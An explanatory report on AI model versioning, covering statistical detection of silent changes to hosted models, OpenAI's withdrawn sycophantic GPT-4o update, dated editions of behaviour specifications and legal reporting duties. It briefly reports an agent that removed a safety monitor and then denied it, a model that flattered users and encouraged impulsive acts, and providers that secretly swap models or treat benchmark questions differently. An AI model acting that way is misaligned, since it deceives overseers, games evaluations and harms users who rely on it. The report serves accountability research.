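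Researchers therefore collect many answers and test whether two sets could plausibly have come from the same system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) take this approach in *Model Equality Testing*. With an open-weight model, an auditor can run the published weights and compare the results with those of a commercial host. They found that some hosts' versions differed more from the original than a completely different model would have. With a closed model, an auditor can only compare the service with its own earlier answers. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by applying a standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to samples of generated text. It also suggests that developers could share the cost by running community "observatories".

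A provider could also try to mislead the auditor. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider providers that secretly use a lower-precision version of a model, send only a random share of requests to a cheaper model, recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently, or limit the information they return.

Watching many models continuously with long text samples is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Some APIs return log probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model considered each of its leading candidates for the next token. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. They repeat the request several times and average the results for each candidate, because the numbers fluctuate even when the model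 is unchanged. To compare two periods they calculate

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of candidate tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. They then shuffle the samples between the periods many times and recalculate S. If random shuffling rarely gives a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some altered by only one step of extra training. They scored each method by how well it separated changed models from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, a test using algebra questions scored 0.878, and *Model Equality Testing* scored 0.670. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with their method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with *Model Equality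 Testing*.

They then checked 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints belonged to hosts of such models. But the rate was also higher at those hosts. The study's figures imply about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year at the seven companies that mainly serve open-weight models, compared with fewer than 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined. Customers of an open-weight model depend on the host as well as the weights, so the model they use can change even though its weights are public.

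The method found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, one at xAI and two at Azure. One of the Azure changes was in GPT-4o, between June and December 2025. OpenAI's own `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed no change over the same months. This is limited evidence that OpenAI kept its pinned snapshots stable, because the researchers flagged only shifts at least twelve standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, and one token in reply to "x" would probably not reveal a new safety filter or a fault in image handling.

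Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked some providers about the earlier changes in mid-2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a disclosed change from an undisclosed one. In one case, at the host Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a minor change in how the system converts numbers into text.

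Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method for detecting changes to a model needs only the text of its answers. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely answer. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same token every time, even after a slight change in its weights. When two tokens are tied, the model alternates between them, and even a tiny change can make it favour one. The researchers proved that, as temperature approaches zero, the signal falls to zero for ordinary prompts, while for border inputs it grows without limit for almost any change.

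Three new samples from one such prompt would be too few, because an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens gives the same token three times in a row in one case out of four, which looks just like a broken tie. The researchers therefore used five prompts at a time and compared the results with 50 earlier samples from each prompt. In their experiments, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost.

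Researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight, one of which matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January 2026, Together had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together had announced this change, but software that called the old name would have kept working without any sign that the model had been replaced.

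The problem also affects relays, intermediaries that resell access to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares relays' answers with reference "fingerprints" of 16 models and tries to estimate the share of requests a relay sends to a substitute model.

Developers can make these tests harder without intending to. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as its most capable model, does not return log probabilities or let customers set the temperature, so neither of the cheap methods works on it as designed. An auditor would have to collect longer texts again. Terms of service can also be an obstacle. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study restrict benchmarking in theirs, either directly, as Cohere does, or through clauses against building competing products that could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access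 to Claude under a clause against building competing products, and press reports cited benchmarking among its concerns.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A statistical test can show that a model has changed but not whether it has become worse. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's own tests did not measure the update's main fault. The release note mentioned better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.

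According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was also markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old version, the new one, the new one with a revised system prompt and the old one again.

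OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It trains models partly by rewarding answers that score well on a set of signals. For this update it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update passed review because OpenAI's formal tests generally looked good and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but OpenAI followed the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its behaviour specification discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

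In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin", but welcomed the second post, of 2 May, as similar to the reports engineers write after a service failure. In the second post, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, even if user tests looked good.

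OpenAI published a dated note naming GPT-4o on the day it completed the release. But GPT-4o had already had several major updates under that name, and the note did not identify a snapshot or mention the most important change. Under the strict definition, the update was still silent because the note did not tie the changed behaviour to a specific version.

OpenAI had already given a reason for vague notes in August 2024, when it announced a GPT-4o update with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements". It said it would have liked to describe exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. This difficulty only partly excuses the April note, since OpenAI's testers had noticed a change in tone before the release and the company could have said so.

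Since May 2025 OpenAI has partly kept its promise. It has described several small updates in its release notes, including a March 2026 change that reduced teasing phrases at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers. When it found that it had accidentally cut GPT-5.2's thinking time, it published the dates. But on 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, it announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini it had deployed less than a week before. The release notes contain no earlier entry for that version. Most later notes on small updates also describe improvements without listing known limitations.

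Developers who follow ChatGPT's current model through the API have even less documentation. OpenAI announced updates to `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026 without describing how the model's behaviour had changed. As of late August, the ChatGPT release notes had no matching entries for the first two dates. However, the notes are incomplete, since they also omit the launch of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI may have announced these changes elsewhere.

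### Which changes should require new documents

Developers change their systems constantly, and writing a full safety report for every change would be expensive and would soon produce more than readers could keep up with. Developers need a rule for deciding which changes require new testing, which require only a dated note, and which require neither.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A capability trigger would apply when a change shifts a model's benchmark results beyond a threshold, significantly alters which requests it refuses, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The developer would then have to repeat the full evaluation. A drift trigger would apply when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift measurably, and the developer would have to update the documentation. A component trigger would apply whenever the developer changes a part of the system other than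 the weights, such as the system prompt, a safety filter, the router or the tools a model can use. The developer would have to log the change publicly within a set period.

The drift trigger is the most relevant to the GPT-4o update. It might have caught the change if the prompts had included people asking for praise or describing reckless plans, but it might have missed it with the tests OpenAI used at the time. Abraham and Bucknall admit that developers could also learn to make a model perform well on the chosen prompts while its responses to other prompts change. They suggest rotating the prompts or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret.

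Their component trigger covers a one-word edit to a system prompt but not a change to the weights, so a developer could retrain a model slightly and disclose nothing if the results stayed below the other two thresholds. The obvious fix is to also require a log entry for any change to the weights or their precision. A log entry takes little work, and outsiders who detect a shift statistically could check it against the log.

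SB 53 leaves the decision largely to developers, since the California Legislature did not define "substantially modified" and had large developers set their own criteria in their safety frameworks. These criteria are binding to some extent, because large developers must comply with their frameworks and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so. But the Act sets no minimum, so a developer could choose a criterion that few updates would meet. Outsiders may never learn what standard smaller developers use, since they need not publish a framework.

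The Act also leaves unclear which parts of a product count as the model. It defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include a router or a filter. But it identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which suggests that only the weights count. A developer could reasonably conclude that a new system prompt does not modify the model.

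The purpose of SB 53 also suggests a narrow reading. Large developers' reports must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An update that made a chatbot more flattering would probably not change those assessments, so it might well require no new report even with the law in force.

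Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem with software that its makers expect to keep improving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

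Abraham and Bucknall cite medical devices, along with aviation and pharmaceuticals, as evidence that fast-changing industries can operate under rules on modifications. An AI developer could write a similar plan, for example stating in advance that it will adjust its system prompt or replace a filter, and naming the tests that each change must pass. A framework under SB 53 can do some of this, but no agency has to approve it. A plan would also catch only the problems its tests could detect. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle and its formal tests looked good, so a plan built on those tests would probably have allowed the release.

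Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, addresses the narrower problem of knowing which version of a model one is using. It identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files. Changing even one digit in the files produces a different code. Replicate keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the code with the results and later call the same version again. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that developers could give such identifiers to evaluated models and have chosen not to. Publishing the code would not reveal a model's weights, because nobody can reconstruct the files from it.

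A hash would have identified the version of GPT-5 that produced the scores in the system card. It covers only the files that go into it, so a developer would have to include the system prompt and filter settings to identify the whole system. Customers would still have to trust the company to run that version. Researchers have designed mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. In one such system, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe, a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a service that answers in seconds.

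## Dated versions of behaviour specifications

A content hash can show that a customer is using the model a company tested, but outsiders need a behaviour specification to tell whether a strange answer is a fault or something the developer wanted. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a rulebook for its AI in September 2026. When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that even a bad specification would be useful, because readers could tell whether OpenAI had intended a response and whether it had met its own standard.

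For both uses, a reader has to know what the text was on a given date and whether the developer had already trained the model to follow it.

### From text to training to behaviour

Publishing a rule does not change a model. The developer has to turn the text into training material, train the model on it and test the result. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses Claude to produce many kinds of training data, including material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. Training on such rankings makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that ranked higher.

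OpenAI leaves its training methods out of the Model Spec because they may change while the behaviour it wants stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI usually tries to keep the Spec no more than three months ahead of how its models behave.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new edition or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text. No training process can cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

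The training signal that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 is an example of the second reason. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published an edition of the Model Spec under which its models were to act as "a firm sounding board", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic* reported. A reader relying on that text alone would have expected ChatGPT not to flatter its users.

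### How OpenAI dates and announces its editions

OpenAI published the second edition of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025. It put the source text on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and track changes, along with an archive of released versions that starts with that edition. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* placed the text in the public domain, so anyone may copy and keep an old edition. It also said that the company would no longer write a blog post for every update and that readers could follow changes on the Model Spec's website.

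OpenAI has since announced updates in its model release notes. Four of the five notes from September 2025 to October 2026 also link to a blog post. The October 2026 edition has its own page, with the date in the URL.

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First edition |
| 12 February 2025 | Much longer text, in the public domain |
| 12 September 2025 | A new top level of rules, called "root", and principles for models that take actions |
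| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | A section on capabilities and limits; removal of guidance for older models |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; removal of most detailed style guidance |

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* listed no later update up to 24 November 2026.

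According to its August 2026 note, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", explained its principles on relationships between teenagers and the model more clearly, and clarified how a model should respond when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise. It also removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and made a few small edits. The linked blog post is about teenagers, so the announcement gives readers only one sentence on the other changes.

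OpenAI does not identify the deleted guidance in the note. In March 2026, it had given an example of advice that newer models no longer needed. A section called "Be clear and direct" had told earlier models to show their work before answering hard problems that involved calculation. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and pre-reasoning models begin the answer straight away, so if they state the result first, they have no written working to base it on. Reasoning models first generate a long working-out that users mostly do not see. OpenAI said that its current models learn during training to do the working first. This advice may be among the guidance deleted in August, but a reader would have to compare the two editions to find out.

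Deleting old guidance can leave older models without a current description. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API at that time. In August, the newest edition lacked advice that OpenAI had written for models of that generation, so the previous edition would have been a better guide for a customer still using one.

### What the October 2026 change notes left out

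On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also changed how firmly its models must control side effects, the unintended consequences of their actions. OpenAI's release note, which Releasebot reproduces, says that OpenAI revised this guidance, while Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's blog post, says that OpenAI expanded it. The changelog on GitHub adds that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported.

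An instruction's level determines who can override it. In the edition of 27 October 2025, no developer or user can override a root-level rule, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one (OpenAI, 2025). Developers and users can override user-level principles by saying so explicitly. Guidelines are weaker still, because context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

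Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI had moved the side-effects principle down from root level. He regretted the change, but reported an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Even so, a reader who saw only the release note would not know that users can now switch off a rule that nobody could override before.

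Mowshowitz had a comparison of the old and new texts made and used it to check OpenAI's description of the changes. OpenAI said it had retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz found that the deletions included sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious", although some of their content remained. He objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whether or not he is right, readers who were told that OpenAI had retired style guidance had little reason to look for that deletion.

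He also concluded that the new edition was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and that OpenAI had left its most basic prohibitions unchanged. So the number of edits is a poor measure of how much a revision matters. Readers need the changelog to find the important edits, and they need both full texts to check that the changelog is accurate.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic had found that Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they did not mention. The new text explains more of the reasoning behind Anthropic's principles. It keeps some absolute limits, including a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026).

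Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude and warns human readers that it has put precision ahead of accessibility, whereas OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people. The company calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance consistent with it. Anthropic may still give Claude extra guidelines on subjects such as medical advice or cybersecurity, so the constitution does not list every instruction behind an answer. OpenAI likewise says that the public Model Spec may leave out some details.

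Anthropic dates the pages of the PDF edition of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "January 2026". This is less precise than OpenAI's dating by day, since two editions from the same month would carry the same label. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has put its text in the public domain, so outsiders can legally preserve the January edition even if Anthropic replaces it.

Anthropic was using the new text before publishing it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's values that was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Willison treats the January constitution as its official release. Anyone who checked Opus 4.5 against the published constitution when the model came out would have used the 2023 text,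 which Anthropic was already replacing.

Anthropic also publishes system prompts. Willison compares the constitution, at more than 35,000 tokens, with the published prompt for Opus 4.5, which is less than a tenth as long. Anthropic can change how a model behaves from the next conversation by updating its system prompt, whereas a new constitution affects only models trained on it afterwards. The prompt is also easier to match to a model because Anthropic published it for a named one.

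### Matching a model to an edition

OpenAI and Anthropic both define the scope of their specifications without listing model versions. The Model Spec applies to the models behind OpenAI's products, including the API. The constitution applies to Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic says some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. It is unclear whether the constitution covers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells only to approved customers but may not have built for a specialised use.

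Release dates do not reliably show which edition a model was trained on. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, three days before the new Model Spec, which suggests that it was trained on the August text. But it could have been trained on the new one, since the Opus 4.5 case shows that a developer may train a model on a text months before publishing it. A model released after a new edition may equally have been trained on the previous one, given OpenAI's own estimate of a lag of up to three months. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out in the API on 17 November, do not name an edition.

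Model names do not solve the problem either. On the day OpenAI published the October edition, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering. Releasebot's copy of the note shows that the update applied to free users, users on the cheaper Go plan and people who were not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, OpenAI changed only the fallback model that ChatGPT uses after they reach their message limits. The October edition therefore applied to two different versions of GPT-6.

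For now, a reader can usually tell which version of a behaviour specification was public when a model came out, but not which version OpenAI or Anthropic used to train it. Developers could solve most of this problem by stating in each model report which version they used. That would not prove how they trained the model, but it would give outsiders a specific claim to test.

### Testing models against the Model Spec

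OpenAI released its own test of adherence to the Model Spec in March 2026. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) picked out 225 important clauses of the spec and wrote 596 short conversations to test them, with help from models such as GPT-5. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The correct response is one haiku, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's.

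GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. It received the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance meant in that case, and gave each answer five scores from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe counted an answer as compliant only if its median score was 6 or 7. To check these notes, they wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and investigated any disagreement with the grader.

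| Model | Released before or after the December 2025 edition | Compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before | 72% |
| o3 | Before | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | Before | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Before | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | After | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | After | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but the differences among the newer models are small. With 596 prompts, a score near 89% has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the test does not show that GPT-5 Thinking follows the Model Spec better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers when it got the highest score. The checks against human labels make gross grading errors less likely, but they don't rule out a preference for answers in the grader's own style.

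Guo and Wolfe acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with older models. They judged every model by a recent edition of the Model Spec, so GPT-4o could lose points for ignoring a rule that OpenAI added after training it. They believe the scores still reflect real improvement, and GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by at least 10 points in almost every section. But they did not report how each model scored against the edition of its own time, so readers cannot tell how much of the 17-point gap comes from changes to the text.

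The test also leaves out the behaviour that OpenAI has been revising most actively. It covers only text conversations about everyday requests. OpenAI uses separate internal tests for images and for agents, which are models that take actions on their own. It added principles for agents in September 2025 and changed the one on side effects in October 2026. Constantin reports that, in the week before the October edition, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and later denied it. A score of 87% on short conversations is little evidence of how likely that kind of failure is. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

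Faults in the text can also make a model's compliance hard to judge. Mowshowitz thinks that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. In March, OpenAI had written that good examples should bring difficult conflicts to the surface and take a clear position on them. Mowshowitz also points out an odd gap in a new root-level rule. Under the rule, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it seems to be in a simulation or a test, but the rule does not mention the intended effects. This is one reader's judgement, but an evaluator would struggle to score a model on a rule that leaves out the main case.

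### Reasons for a living document, and the objection

OpenAI has good reasons to keep revising the Model Spec. In 2024 it had little need for detailed rules about agents, and advice written for older models became redundant as training improved. Users also find cases that its staff did not foresee. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, because no constitution can settle every dispute in advance. It argues that publishing the rules also restrains the company, since it has to make any change explicit. It wants the text to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target". Anthropic's experience with its 2023 constitution also supports revision, since keeping the old text for the sake of stability would have kept instructions that Claude applied badly.

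One objection to behaviour specifications is that a developer can always meet a standard it can rewrite. OpenAI says that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and may fix it by changing either the model or the text. Changing the text is sometimes right, because a rule can be wrong, but an outsider who reported a violation could be told two months later that the rule had been removed.

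OpenAI's standing disclaimer weakens the standard further. In October 2025 and again in October 2026, OpenAI said that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The disclaimer is honest, but it covers any failure and does not specify which sections the models fail to follow. The test by Guo and Wolfe partly fills that gap by comparing models section by section. Anthropic promises to report, in its system cards and elsewhere, where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, which ties the shortfalls to particular models.

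The October edition also gives outsiders fewer fixed expectations to test. OpenAI now wants GPT to adapt its style to each person's preferences and to use earlier conversations as evidence of what they want. In an example Infobae describes, a user asks for help comparing job offers, and the model may apply priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Two testers with different chat histories could therefore get different answers to the same question, and both could be correct.

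Dated editions answer much of the objection, because OpenAI cannot alter an edition that other people have already copied. A critic can quote the rule that was public on the day of a failure, even if OpenAI has since changed it. But the critic cannot show that OpenAI had trained the model to follow that rule, and OpenAI can reply that it had not yet done so. If each model report named the edition used in training, OpenAI could test a new model against both that edition and the current one. A model that did well on its training edition but badly on the current one would be out of date. If it did badly on its training edition, OpenAI could not blame the fault on later changes to the specification.

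## What model reports contain and when they appear

A developer could name the edition of its behaviour specification by adding one line to a model report. These reports consist mostly of test results, which outsiders depend on because they can seldom run the same tests before a model goes on sale. California and the European Union set a minimum for what the reports must contain, and New York will do the same in January 2027.

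### What California, the EU and New York require

Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model must publish, by the time it deploys the model, its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their safety frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the frameworks.

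The California Legislature found that voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient, and that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act standardises little beyond these headings. It does not list the tests a developer must run or set a length for the summaries. A developer does not have to report how many questions a test contained, when it was run, the identifier of the snapshot tested or how the results compared with those of human experts. The Act encourages developers to match industry best practice but does not require it. A large developer could arguably comply by writing that it had assessed a model for biological risk under its framework, without outside help, and that the model had stayed below the threshold. The Act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this does not require a developer to add detail to a short, accurate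 report.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a Model Documentation Form. The form sets out the technical documentation that the Act requires, including subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as the model's architecture and the energy used in training. It also has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of its files. Each item is marked to show whether the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers are entitled to it. The public is not entitled to any of the information, although developers may publish it. The form has no entry for the results of dangerous-capability tests, which developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office in a separate document under the Code's safety chapter.

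The public in California can read a large developer's conclusions about risk but may learn nothing about how it built the model. European regulators can obtain both kinds of information, but the European public is promised only a summary of the training content. Neither the Californian report nor the European form requires a developer to publish a test in enough detail for anyone else to repeat it.

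| | California (SB 53) | EU documentation form | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Public | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Public |
| Technical detail about training | Not required | Required | Not among the main duties |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk results | Large developers | Not in the form | Large developers |
| Timing | By deployment | By the time the model reaches the EU market | By deployment |
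| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 for new models | 1 January 2027 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York. Frontier developers of any size must publish a basic report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and large ones must add their risk assessments, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

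A developer that already writes a Californian report can probably reuse most of it in New York. The bigger difference is in supervision. Large developers must register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal on 10 November 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the office review safety frameworks.

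New York's framework duty is also worded a little more strictly. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as risk thresholds, while *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also lists a section on rulemaking authority. If officials use that power to prescribe what a summary of test results must include, New York could fill the largest gap in California's law. Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, instead includes independent audits of compliance, Infobae reports.

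### What a reader needs to know about a test

Readers need context to interpret a test score. If a developer reports that its model answered 59% of the questions in a virology test correctly, a reader can't judge whether that matters without knowing what the questions were like, how the developer graded the answers, what a human virologist would have scored, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. Testers call this last part elicitation, and it includes writing better instructions, giving the model more attempts or letting it use tools. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

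McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned such questions into a reporting standard, which they developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, on chemical and biological subjects. It does not cover red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make a model misbehave, or trials that measure how much a model helps people complete a task. The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

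- **Relevance.** The developer explains which threat the test concerns and which scores would raise or settle the worry, and prints a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and scoring.** The developer gives the number and type of questions, and explains who or what graded the answers and how reliably.
- **Elicitation.** The developer names the exact version it tested, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques it used to draw out the model's abilities.
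- **Performance.** The developer gives typical scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs and the results under other conditions.
- **Comparison.** The developer reports how well people did on the test and how it recruited them, or explains why it used another yardstick.
- **Interpretation.** The developer connects the results to its conclusion about risk, names the evidence that would prove that conclusion wrong, and states how long its staff had to study the results before deployment.

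The standard assesses only how tests are reported, so a developer could meet every criterion with a perfectly documented but useless test. If details might help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Its best example comes from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI had used the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as o1, an earlier model. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

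OpenAI did state the type of question, as STREAM asks. It used a "single select" format, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score the easier format could meaningfully measure, which would have hidden an improvement. The two tests also used slightly different sets of questions, which may account for some of the gap.

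SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have added a sentence on how the format might affect the scores, to warn readers against treating the tie as proof that nothing had changed. It gave such an explanation in the same report for ProtocolQA, a benchmark it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

OpenAI's virology result meets only some of the other criteria. OpenAI included human experts' scores for comparison but did not label confidence intervals, so readers could not tell how large a difference between o3 and o1 the test might have missed. Like the other two developers, it gave no sample question, did not fully describe its elicitation and did not say what would have made it abandon its conclusion.

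In contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report labelled the confidence intervals but left out the human scores, and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues looked up experts' scores in the papers that introduced the benchmarks and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others. They acknowledge that the experts took the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison favours the model. Even so, a reader who sees that a model performs about as well as specialists will worry more than one who sees that it outperformed its predecessor.

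| Report | Best-documented test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (16 April 2025) | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | A set of laboratory-biology tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June 2025) | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to some tests. Across the three reports, at least one developer partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, and none met the other seven even partly. A developer that adopted the best practices of the other two would therefore have done much better than any of the three did.

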